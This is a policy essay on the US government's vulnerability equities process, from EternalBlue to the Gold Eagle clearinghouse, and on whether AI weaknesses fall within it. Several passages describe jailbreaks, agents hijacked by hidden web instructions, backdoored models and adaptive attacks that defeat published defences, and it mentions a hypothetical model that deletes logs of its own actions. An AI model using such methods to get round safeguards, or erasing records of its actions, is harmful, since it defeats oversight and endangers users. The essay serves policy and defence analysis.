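The case for earlier disclosure is weaker for NotPetya, because it could also infect patched machines using stolen passwords. Ledgett (2017), in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession*, says that the passwords caused most of the damage and that the attackers behind both outbreaks would probably have found other flaws to use. The second claim is plausible for NotPetya, whose makers had already broken into a software company, but less so for WannaCry, which Ledgett himself calls poorly executed and which spread so widely because EternalBlue let it move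 between machines without any user action.

Earlier disclosure would also have cost the NSA up to five years of intelligence. Nobody outside the government can say what that was worth.

### Was it reasonable to keep the flaw?

Ledgett was the NSA's deputy director from January 2014 to April 2017, much of the time it held EternalBlue. He argues that disclosing every flaw would amount to unilateral disarmament, because neither allies nor adversaries would do the same. The United States uses undisclosed flaws to protect troops and break up terrorist plots, and he thinks people would die if it gave them up. He blames WannaCry on the criminals and, to some extent, on vendors who sold flawed software and customers who did not update it. He wrongly describes WannaCry as exploiting the obsolete Windows XP, when most of the infected NHS machines ran a version that Microsoft still supported.

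A narrower defence is that the NSA could reasonably keep the flaw until it was stolen, and was then right to tell Microsoft. Lawfare's *Shadow Brokers Redux* sets out a similar standard, under which the NSA may keep NOBUS flaws but must disclose them once it knows an adversary has them.

The trouble with this standard is that the NSA may not know whether a flaw is still secret. Schneier estimated that the leaked files were stolen in 2012 or 2013, based on the dates in them and their limited support for Windows 8. If he is right, someone else had the exploit for most of the time the NSA was using it. Buckeye also had related tools by 2016. The agency would have been acting reasonably on what it knew, even though the flaw was no longer secret.

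Critics therefore say that the NSA should have planned for the risk of theft from the beginning. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and called on governments to report flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them. Even people who support some stockpiling can accept the point about theft. If a tool had a hypothetical 5 percent chance each year of leaking or falling into a target's hands, the chance over five years would be about 23 percent. Any steady yearly risk adds up in this way, so a flaw worth keeping for six months may not be worth keeping for five years.

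For this reason, Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked its secrets in 2013, proposed that agencies disclose each flaw after 90 days and switch to a new one, according to The Washington Times. Under such a rule, the NSA would have told Microsoft about EternalBlue's flaw by about 2012 and would have had no reason to spend years perfecting the exploit.

### Retention, custody, warning and patching

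The equities process could have prevented only part of this. The decision to keep the flaw fell within its scope, and most of the defensive questions in the later charter would have counted against keeping a flaw that exposed so many Windows computers. But reviewing flaws one at a time would still have missed the risk of losing many tools at once, as happened when the Shadow Brokers obtained them.

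The NSA was also responsible for securing its tools, and it did so badly. Fifteen months into the investigation, officials still did not know whether a hacker, an insider or both had taken them, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. The authorities had arrested three employees since 2015 for removing classified files, and investigators feared that others were still at the agency. Ledgett has objections to disclosure, but he agrees that whoever keeps a flaw must guard it adequately.

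The NSA warned Microsoft late and did too little to alert the public. Seven months passed between the first leak and the patch, though the agency may not have realised at once that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, credited the NSA with telling Microsoft but regretted that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was. Before 14 April, a prominent public warning might have helped attackers. After that date they had the code anyway, and WannaCry was still four weeks away.

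Slow patching was mostly outside the NSA's control. Before the attack, inspectors had checked the cybersecurity of 88 English trusts and failed every one, but they had no power to make the trusts improve. The health department had no formal way to find out whether trusts had acted on the March and April alerts. The National Audit Office pointed out that properly managed firewalls would have kept WannaCry out even where trusts could not install the patch.

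## What does the public record of the process show, and what do its critics say?

EternalBlue is a single case, and the public knows about it only because someone stole it. For the process as a whole, outsiders have a percentage from 2015, an estimate from 2016 and a count of one year's disclosures, which aren't enough to work out what share of flaws the government keeps.

### The 91 percent claim

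The NSA stated in *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015), a public question-and-answer sheet, that it had historically released more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. Vendors had already fixed some of the rest, and the agency had kept others for national security reasons, according to Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015). The agency did not say how many fell into each group, so the share it deliberately kept is known only to be under 9 percent.

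But current and former officials soon said the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before telling vendors about them, The Japan Times (2015) reported. If so, a flaw that the agency exploited for four years and then reported would count as disclosed, just like one it reported the next day. Even the EternalBlue flaw could count, since the NSA apparently told Microsoft about it eventually.

A percentage is also hard to interpret without a total. Schneier pointed out in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the other 9 percent could be one flaw or a thousand. Chaouki Bekrar, the founder of the zero-day buyer Zerodium, noted in Nextgov's article that flaws also differ in value. An agency could disclose 95 minor flaws, keep the five most powerful, and truthfully say it discloses 95 percent.

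The NSA's 91 percent figure also covers years before the White House revived the interagency process. In *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Zetter quotes Michael Daniel as confirming that the agency's cases were not reaching the National Security Council then. The figure therefore partly reflects choices the NSA made on its own.

In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016), Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University, estimated that the government's stockpile was in the dozens, much smaller than many people feared. He was inferring this from outside the government, which had published no count. Healey thought the government had a good process for a critical job, but he wanted the president to close loopholes and make it more transparent.

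### Thirty-nine disclosures

The first official count became public in early 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden released a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public through the VEP in fiscal year 2023, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023. Twenty-nine were new submissions, and the board had reconsidered the other ten from earlier years.

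Those ten flaws are the most informative part of the document because they show that the yearly review of retained flaws can lead to disclosure, and that the government held at least ten undisclosed flaws when the fiscal year began. That minimum is consistent with Healey's estimate of dozens, but also with a total in the hundreds.

It is not clear why the board changed its mind. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and used to work at Microsoft, told Zetter that at each earlier review the members must have decided that the risk had not grown enough to justify disclosing the flaws. If they changed course because someone else had started exploiting the flaws, that would be evidence of how often rivals find flaws that the United States is keeping secret. If the agencies had finished using the ten flaws, the decision would instead support the officials who said that agencies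 disclose flaws after using them.

ODNI was also supposed to report how many of the disclosed flaws vendors had patched. It wrote that the number was unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect this information. Yet the 2017 charter requires the agency that discloses a flaw to follow up on the vendor's response, so either the agencies are not following up or nobody is compiling the results.

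### Why nobody can calculate the share retained

Section 6720 of Public Law 116-92, passed in December 2019 and now section 3316a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires these figures. (ODNI's document misprints the section number as 6270.) Each year the Director of National Intelligence must tell the congressional intelligence committees how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many they excluded from review in each category, and how many the government disclosed. These figures go in a classified report, whose unclassified appendix need only give the number disclosed and the number known to be patched.

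The public therefore knows how many flaws the board disclosed but not how many it decided on, so no one can calculate the share retained from the published figures. The board disclosed 29 flaws in fiscal 2023. If it kept three new ones that year, it retained about 9 percent of the 32, much as the NSA claimed in 2015. If it kept 29, the share was half, and if it kept 290, the share was 91 percent.

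Even the classified number of submissions would be an incomplete count, because it leaves out flaws that agencies excluded from review and covers only one year's new cases, not the stock from earlier years. A Wyden aide told Zetter that the public also cannot see how often the agencies agree, how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many decisions come from appeals.

In March 2022, Congress added a requirement to publish the appendices. Zetter wrote that ODNI should have produced them going back to 2018 but had released only the one for 2023. No appendix for fiscal 2024 or 2025 appears to be public.

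### A disclosure with the NSA's name on it

The best-known disclosure is the Windows certificate flaw of January 2020 (CVE-2020-0601). OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* recorded praise for the National Security Agency's cultural shift from offence to defence, but questioned whether the process itself was sound.

The case shows that the NSA will sometimes disclose a flaw with obvious intelligence value. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency used the flaw first, because the date of discovery is not public and well-run espionage is designed to escape notice.

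Generalising from this case is also risky because the NSA chose to publicise it, whereas thieves exposed EternalBlue. Most decisions fall somewhere between these two and get no publicity, which is why the missing totals matter so much.

### Flaws that the board never reviews

Critics mostly accept that the government will keep some flaws secret. The White House argued in 2017 that it needed to preserve some ability to act against extremely capable actors it might otherwise fail to detect. Critics mainly question how the government chooses which flaws to keep secret and whether anyone can check those choices.

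One complaint is that the process exempts flaws the government buys under a non-disclosure agreement. Zetter explains that a seller would ask for such an agreement when it wants to offer the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that other buyers may well have too, and keeping those secret offers the least advantage.

In the government's defence, refusing such terms might not get the flaw fixed. The seller could take it to someone else, leaving the vendor still unaware of the flaw and the United States without a tool. There is also some record of exempt flaws, since the board's chair is told about them and the intelligence committees are supposed to get the totals.

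This answers the charge of total secrecy, but it doesn't explain why the board shouldn't discuss the purchase. Its members could weigh the danger to American users before an agency signs. After that, the agreement restricts what the government can do, however dangerous the flaw turns out to be.

### Who has a say

Critics also object to the NSA serving as secretariat, even though the agency does not have the final say. Outsiders can't check whether it does the job neutrally, and this complaint is harder to answer. Publishing how often defensive agencies lose votes would help the public judge whether the NSA's role affects decisions.

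Civil liberties groups objected early on that only government agencies take part and that nobody on the board represents the public. According to War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, critics have demanded private-sector representation, common assessment standards, shorter retention of vulnerabilities and more frequent reviews.

Giving industry a seat in the process would be awkward. A flaw leaves the process once its vendor knows about it, so including a Microsoft employee in a discussion of a Windows flaw would end the discussion. An employee of another company would learn about unpatched flaws in a competitor's product. An independent inspector who examines decisions afterwards, as Britain's does, would avoid both problems but could not represent the public while a case is still open.

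Moussouris's more basic worry is that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. She told Zetter that Microsoft may know how many of its direct customers run a piece of code, but it struggles to find out how many other companies have built that code into medical devices, banking machines or infrastructure. She questioned how the government could judge this if vendors can't.

Government agencies have some information that vendors lack, such as which targets foreign hackers are pursuing. This helps them predict who might attack, but not how many devices are vulnerable. Since the board will often have to guess, its starting assumption matters a great deal. If it starts by favouring disclosure, an agency at least has to make a case for secrecy before leaving an unknown number of users exposed.

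### A policy that the president can change

That assumption comes from a White House policy, which a president can replace without asking Congress. Healey told Zetter that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing it, so that agencies would keep flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them. When Zetter wrote, the administration had promised to expand offensive hacking.

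In May 2017, days after WannaCry, senators introduced the PATCH Act, which would have established the board by statute but never passed. It would have made the Secretary of Homeland Security the board's chair, giving the leading role to a department whose main interest is defence.

Congress has put only the reporting part of the process into law. Under section 3316a, an intelligence agency that significantly changes how it decides whether to submit flaws must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days. This duty might not apply if a president told the board to give more weight to offence, because that would change how the board decides what to do with submitted flaws rather than how agencies decide which flaws to submit.

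Supporters of the current arrangement can reply that the executive branch can adapt a policy faster than Congress can amend a statute, which helps when technology changes quickly. The reporting law also gives reason to doubt that a statute would be enough. It has been in force since 2019, but the public has seen only one appendix, which lacks the figure on patches. A statutory preference for disclosure would be harder for a president to drop quietly, but someone would still have to enforce it.

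### Reports that do not reach the public

Before Congress required any reporting, the government's own 2017 charter required the secretariat to write an annual report with at least an unclassified executive summary. Third Way, a centrist think tank, complained in *To Patch or Not to Patch* that no such summary had been released, and that even Congress could examine the classified details only in closed sessions of the two intelligence committees. Wyden's office does not think those committees get enough information for proper oversight.

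The best argument for secrecy is that detailed figures might help an adversary. A list of retained flaws by product would show foreign intelligence services where to look, and even a sudden jump in the total could suggest that the United States had found a major new source of flaws.

But old totals seem unlikely to do much damage. ODNI has already published the number of disclosures for a whole year. It could add the number of submissions after a delay of two or three years without naming a product or revealing whether a particular flaw still worked. Outsiders could then calculate the share of submissions disclosed in fiscal 2023, which at present could be almost any percentage, and test the claim that the government discloses most of what it finds.

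### When AI finds flaws faster than a board can meet

All these criticisms concern a process that disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found almost six times as many in Microsoft's collaboration software SharePoint, with 90 bugs rated "critical" and 141 rated "important", according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. A Microsoft manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

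Microsoft found those bugs in its own code, so they didn't need to go through the VEP. But the NSA has tried the same model on Microsoft's products, and an agency using such a tool could find far more flaws than the board is used to seeing.

If agencies submitted 200 flaws a month and disagreed about one in ten, the board would face 20 disputes at each monthly meeting. At half an hour each, they would take ten hours. If the board kept all 20 flaws secret, they would come back for review every year. By the third year, it would be reviewing 40 old flaws a month on top of the new disputes, assuming none had been patched or disclosed. The members would have to rush their decisions or let the queue grow, and vendors would not be told about flaws still in the queue.

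Many of the flaws could bypass the board, however, because there is an exception for those that an agency finds through research and plans to disclose quickly. The backlog would come from flaws that some agency wants to keep secret, and their number depends on policy as well as technology. If agencies submitted only their most valuable finds and disclosed the rest immediately, the board might be able to keep up.

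In a September 2026 Lawfare article, Healey and Daniel argue that the United States must change how it retains flaws for offensive operations because AI will soon discover so many of them. Both men have defended the process in the past, but the article's subtitle refers to "moving beyond" it.

### Gold Eagle

The Trump administration has responded to the flood mainly by ordering a new body for defence. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

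The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants did not duplicate work. It would also find flaws itself, verify them, and help decide which to patch first. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could choose whether to join.

The administration announced the result, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. A senior official said government and industry engineers would work together on fixes, and staff were building a way to share flaws without leaking them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it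 would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

A month later the plan looked more modest. *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a CISA fact sheet of 14 August that recast Gold Eagle as a filter that removes duplicate reports and passes the rest to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE, which CISA already used to coordinate disclosures. ExecutiveGov reported that a submission that meets the usual requirements opens a case in VINCE, and that Gold Eagle is meant to supplement private companies' work rather than replace it.

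Section 2(d) of the order covers the distribution of patches, but the order leaves the procedure for others to work out. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) was therefore a little unfair when it complained in June that the order did not address how flaws found by machines would reach defenders.

Security specialists disagree about whether Gold Eagle is worth having. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well. He thought the government should instead rebuild CISA, which had lost staff and partnerships since Congress put it in charge of raising awareness of vulnerabilities.

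Moussouris was more hopeful. She thought that removing duplicates, confirming which flaws were real and sending the fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. But she doubted that Treasury had the experience or the trust of researchers to lead the effort, and she warned that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months.

The flaws in Gold Eagle's database could be stolen, as EternalBlue was. Moussouris pointed out that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand software companies and projects. Gold Eagle is supposed to get flaws fixed quickly, so each entry should lose its value to attackers sooner than an exploit held by the NSA. But if the analysts fall behind, the database will accumulate flaws that attackers can still use.

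Companies also have legal worries. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advised them to check whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would protect them from liability when they share information through Gold Eagle. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The senior official at the launch had said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

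### Does a flaw sent to Gold Eagle go through the VEP?

The executive order does not mention the VEP, and press and legal accounts of CISA's August guidance describe how Gold Eagle relates to VINCE but not how it relates to the VEP. Gold Eagle and the VEP still overlap, because Gold Eagle is meant to collect the kind of new, unpublicised flaw that the U.S. government's VEP charter covers.

If a bank's AI tool finds a flaw in a popular router and the bank reports it to Gold Eagle before the manufacturer knows, the government holds a zero-day. CISA could probably use the same exception to pass it directly to the manufacturer. The order gives the NSA a role in forming the clearinghouse, but it is less clear whether the NSA could ask the board to hold the flaw back, or could use it while the manufacturer is still writing the patch.

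Either step would defeat Gold Eagle's purpose, and the administration has given no sign that it intends either. But participation is voluntary, and a bank that suspected its reports might end up as hacking tools would have good reason to report directly to the vendor instead. The government could remove the doubt by publishing a short rule that everything Gold Eagle receives goes to the vendor without an equities review, but it does not appear to have done so.

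## Would an AI model's weakness fall under the process as written?

The VEP charter covers some AI weaknesses fairly clearly, such as a flaw that lets a web page hijack an agent. Others fit only if its definitions are read broadly, and some hardly fit at all. The definitions were written with software and hardware in mind, so officials would have to work out how to apply them to trained models.

### The tests a flaw has to pass

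The U.S. government charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Information loses confidentiality when the wrong people read it, integrity when someone improperly alters it, and availability when its owners can't access it.

The word "or" matters a good deal for AI, because a user who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has exploited it, even if it hasn't leaked or altered anyone's data.

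A flaw must also be a zero-day, meaning the vendor does not already know about it. Two of the charter's exclusions are especially relevant to AI. One covers "misuse of available device features", and the other covers the discovery that a system has no inherent security features. The second would exclude, for example, a factory controller that accepts commands from anyone who connects to it, because it has no security feature that could be flawed.

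The agency that finds a weakness is the first to judge whether it qualifies. If the agency decides it doesn't, the rest of the board may never hear of it. Unclear definitions therefore give the most freedom to an agency that wants to keep its discovery to itself.

### Five cases

| Weakness | Meets the definition? | Unknown to the vendor? | Possible exclusion | Within the VEP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
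| New jailbreak of a hosted US model | Yes | Usually | Misuse of features | Probably |
| Agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page | Yes | Often, for a particular product | Misuse of features, but weakly | Yes |
| Backdoor trigger in an open-weight model | Yes | Only if the developer did not plant it | None | Depends on who planted it |
| Input that blinds a military image classifier | Yes | Usually, if there is a vendor | No security features | On a literal reading |
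| Evidence that a model pursues unintended aims | Sometimes | Depends on who ran the tests | None that clearly fits | Rarely |

Suppose the NSA finds wording that gets a hosted American model to help with cyberattacks. This jailbreak probably belongs in the process. The main argument against submitting it is that a chatbot exists to accept text and answer it, so the jailbreaker has only misused an available feature. But the developer trained the model to refuse such requests, and that refusal is a security feature, which the jailbreak defeats.

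An agency that disagreed could point to industry practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

The hijacked agent is an easier case. If text on a web page can make an agent send its user's files to a stranger, the user loses confidentiality in the ordinary sense. The page's author had no right to give the agent orders, so it would be odd to call this the misuse of a feature. But much depends on what the agent can access. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that a basic chatbot may not be vulnerable to such instructions, while one with access to email or a calendar needs protection from them.

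Whether the charter applies to a backdoor depends on who planted it. If an outsider poisoned the training data without the developer's knowledge, the charter applies. If the developer planted the backdoor, the agency would not have to submit it, because the vendor already knows about it, even if no user does. The drafters presumably wanted to spare the board flaws that vendors were already fixing, and did not plan for a vendor who was also the attacker. An agency that finds a trigger may not be able to tell who planted it, and therefore whether the charter applies.

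The military case might involve a paint pattern that makes a foreign army's drones fail to detect tanks. The pattern corrupts the information the drone operators rely on, so it affects integrity. But many image models have no defence against altered inputs, and an agency could say that these models have no inherent security features.

Britain has a similar exception. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) note in *Securing AI* that its government does not disclose flaws in "vulnerable-by-design" software, because it sees no security benefit in fixing one flaw among many. They warn that the same reasoning could leave users of many machine-learning systems unaware of the risks. The exclusion is harder to defend if the developer has trained the classifier to resist altered images, because the model then has a security feature that the pattern defeats.

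It may also be unclear whether the pattern is exploitable. In Lohn and Hoffman's example, a single frame from the wrong angle could reveal a missile launcher disguised with paint.

Evidence of misalignment fits the definition worst, because there may be no attacker. A model that deletes the logs of its own actions damages the integrity of information, which the second half of the definition covers even if nobody exploits the weakness. But if researchers find only an internal signal that suggests an unintended aim, they can't yet point to any effect on information. An adversary who learned which conditions bring out the behaviour could create them deliberately, and the weakness would then resemble a backdoor, but most evidence of misalignment is likely to be too general to identify those conditions.

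### What counts as one new flaw?

Software practice suggests that a new jailbreak would count as a new flaw, though an agency could claim that every jailbreak is already public because everyone in the field knows that language models can be jailbroken. Programmers have known for decades about buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold, but each new overflow in a product still counts as new because the vendor can fix it separately.

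Jailbreaks are harder to count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide variety of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. The researchers combined simple techniques that were already public. Under the charter, an agency with the same results could defend submitting hundreds of flaws, one flaw or none. A sensible rule would treat a jailbreak as new if the developer has not seen it and existing safeguards do not stop it.

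A second difficulty is that models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may not justify changing the system. A report of a simple method for getting any email past the filter would be more useful.

The charter sets no error rate at which ordinary mistakes become a vulnerability. Suppose a developer states that a classifier misses 10 percent of tanks, and an agency finds that it misses 14 out of 100 in snow. If the true rate in snow were still 10 percent, the agency would see 14 or more misses by chance about one time in eight. It would be very unlikely to see 140 or more out of 1,000. An engineer can find and read a faulty line of code without this kind of calculation.

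### Who is the vendor?

The process assumes that someone outside the government makes the product and can fix it. A foreign army that trains its own classifier is barely a vendor, and telling it about a weakness would directly help an opposing military. The charter has no separate route for this case. The board could review the weakness and vote to retain it, but its questions about commercial relations and patching would matter little to the decision.

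A classifier built for the American military raises the opposite problem. Its contractor is a vendor, but the government may be the only customer and can order changes without debating disclosure.

Open-weight models have too many possible vendors. A company may download a model, train it further on its own data and sell the result. Lohn and Hoffman point out that a weakness may then exist in one user's version but not in another's, even though both share a base model. An agency could tell the original developer about a flaw that only a later company can fix.

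### The dispute over CVE identifiers

Security specialists have been arguing publicly about a similar question in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program. The program gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2020-0601 for the Windows certificate flaw, so that people know they are discussing the same one. The dispute shows how specialists might apply definitions like the charter's to AI, although a CVE identifier does not determine whether a flaw belongs in the VEP.

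The chip company NVIDIA opposes assigning CVE identifiers to most model weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares these weaknesses to SQL injection, an attack in which someone slips database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passed the commands along. On this view, a jailbroken model is also doing what its training produced, and the surrounding application should have caught the hostile input. An identifier would only repeat that all models are susceptible to a known family of attacks. NVIDIA allows one possible exception for deliberately backdoored models, because people can track a specific set of poisoned weights.

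The argument works well for the hijacked agent, because an application developer can restrict its permissions. It is less convincing for a jailbreak, since developers train models to refuse and users rely on those refusals. NVIDIA also describes CVE policy as requiring a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, has a broader definition that includes "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one. A model's refusal to help with weapons could easily count as such a policy.

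Other parts of the rules support arguments on both sides. The organisations that assign identifiers must not accept or reject a case solely because it involves AI. But they should not normally count a way around "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, and many safeguards on AI models are imperfect detectors. They may give an identifier to a product that someone has modified to make it malicious, which roughly matches NVIDIA's exception, but they should not give one to a product that was never publicly available, which would rule out most military classifiers.

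The rules also tell these organisations to accept a supplier's own finding that a vulnerability exists, and to assign an identifier if they can't reach a clear decision. A developer that classifies jailbreaks of its model as vulnerabilities could therefore probably get identifiers for them.

Companies disagree about the definition too. Cisco's *Defining Artificial Intelligence Security Vulnerabilities* counts exploitable weaknesses in the model itself as vulnerabilities, but directs reports of bias to the company's ethics channel. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) places attacks such as poisoning outside the traditional CVE categories, much as NVIDIA does, but treats this as a reason to modernise how companies share information. A CVE working group on AI told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of models, and drafted a playbook on which issues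 should get identifiers.

Past decisions offer little guidance. Cattell and colleagues found two CVE identifiers for machine-learning systems, one of them for a weakness that let outsiders build a copy of an email security company's model. The CERT Coordination Center published a notice about a method of getting past the Cylance malware detector, but the method did not receive a CVE identifier.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

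Cattell and colleagues think the word "vulnerability" is too narrow for AI. They propose "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour of a model that falls outside its stated intent and scope. A hiring model that favours one group would have a flaw if its developer had promised fairness, even with no attacker and no data leak.

Coordinated flaw disclosure, a proposed system, relies on an expanded model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. The developer would state its aims as precisely as possible. For example, the developer of a malware detector might promise a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 for each large customer. The card would also list known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year.

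Someone who finds a flaw would send the developer sample inputs, the model's outputs and an explanation of how they conflict with the model card. The developer could reject the report if the samples didn't support it or were statistically biased, or if the behaviour was outside the card's scope. The reporter could then appeal to an independent panel, which could ask the developer for data that is too sensitive to publish. After the developer accepted a report, an automated system would keep the samples and test later versions of the model for the same flaw.

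This would solve some of the charter's problems. Misalignment would count, since a model that pursues unintended aims is by definition outside its stated intent. The tank classifier's 14 percent miss rate could be compared with a published figure.

Developers write their own cards, which is an obvious weakness. A company could avoid most reports by promising very little, and Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the French company Mistral's card for a base model was too sparse for their process. As a partial remedy, they would expand a card's scope to include any use that becomes common, whether or not the developer intended it. That would not help with a military model, which is unlikely to have a public card.

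The broader definition would not transfer easily to the VEP either. A board that had to review every biased or unexpected output would spend most of its time on problems that no intelligence agency wants to exploit. The board could adopt the idea of a stated intent and still consider only flaws that affect security.

### Has anyone proposed an equities process for AI?

No published work appears to set out a full equities process for AI model weaknesses, with rules on which ones agencies must submit and who decides whether to keep them. Lohn and Hoffman come close, comparing machine-learning weaknesses with US disclosure policy and asking whether governments must disclose the ones they know about. But their recommendations are about disclosure in general. They want whoever finds a weakness to inform users as well as vendors, because users may have to protect themselves if no patch exists.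 They do not propose a board or a test for retention.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has called for a government process for jailbreaks. Its proposal followed the June 2026 launch of Fable 5, an Anthropic model for general use. Within days of the launch, the US government shut down access to the model because of an alleged jailbreak that helped with cyberattacks. According to CNAS (2026), the administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak, while Anthropic described it as potentially narrow and supported only by "verbal evidence".

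CNAS wants the government to have a "rational, predictable, and institutionalized process" for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is and responding in proportion. That process would apply after a weakness in an American company's product comes to light, while the VEP covers the earlier decision of whether to tell the company at all. If the partner in the Fable 5 case went to the government before anyone told Anthropic, the government briefly held what would probably count as a zero-day under the charter.

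## Can an AI weakness be patched, and how soon would others find it?

Once a weakness enters the process, the board has to estimate how much disclosure would help and how long the weakness would stay secret if the government withheld it. AI models differ from ordinary software in both respects. Developers can rarely remove a weakness completely, and one attack often works on several companies' models.

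### What a fix does

The VEP charter expects vendors to patch the flaws they learn about, and a software patch normally removes the fault. Microsoft patched the Windows certificate flaw by correcting the code that checked certificates. A patched computer would then reject every certificate forged in the same way. Some fixes take a long time or have drawbacks. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws whose fixes made computers run more slowly.

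A model usually has no faulty line of code to correct, so developers rely on other measures. They can retrain the model on examples of the attack, each paired with the response they want. They can add a filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs. Or they can monitor how customers use the model and block anyone who seems to be attacking it.

Retraining, filtering and monitoring make an attack less likely to succeed, but rarely make it impossible. A retrained model may resist the attacks it was trained on and close variations on them, but nobody can list every input an attacker might try. A filter is often a trained model too, and makes its own mistakes. Monitoring works only if somebody notices the attack in time.

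Even a low failure rate can leave a model open to a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently has a 0.5 percent chance of success, someone who makes 200 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Making a model more resistant to attack can also make it worse at its job. In 2022, Lohn and Hoffman described the winning entry in a competition to protect image classifiers from altered images. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and its designers had to train it on more than a billion additional images. Altered images still fooled it more than half the time.

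A defence against one attack may even help another attack succeed. In Lohn and Hoffman's example, protecting a classifier from changes that hide a tank could make it easier to trick into seeing tanks that are not there. A fix can also be too expensive. OpenAI once found a bug in its language model GPT-3 and left it in place because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

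A defence can look much stronger than it is if its designers test it only against old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against hidden instructions that hijack a model. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence, and they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

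Two of the defences cut the success rate of standard attacks to as little as 1 percent, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. More than 500 people joined an online competition to defeat the defences, and together they succeeded in every scenario.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to defeat. They also tested each defence alone, whereas a company can combine several. How hard a defence is to defeat matters a lot in an equities decision, since a fix that stops only unskilled attackers still protects people from them.

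The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, measures that effort by timing how long its experts take to find universal jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says they have found one for every system they have tested. One model took an expert 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times the effort.

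That is real progress, but the comparison covers only two models and one subject, biological misuse, which companies defend unusually well. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's attack team, described a model that took about five hours to defeat on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The time also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours for their latest models.

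Davies credited the improvement to companies' spending on safeguards. Greater general ability alone did not seem to make models much safer. In data from a public competition, it accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models withstood attacks.

In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team was still succeeding, having got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That isn't directly comparable with the earlier seven hours, which was for a different subject, but it is far longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for subjects other than biology, so strong safeguards may now cover more than biology.

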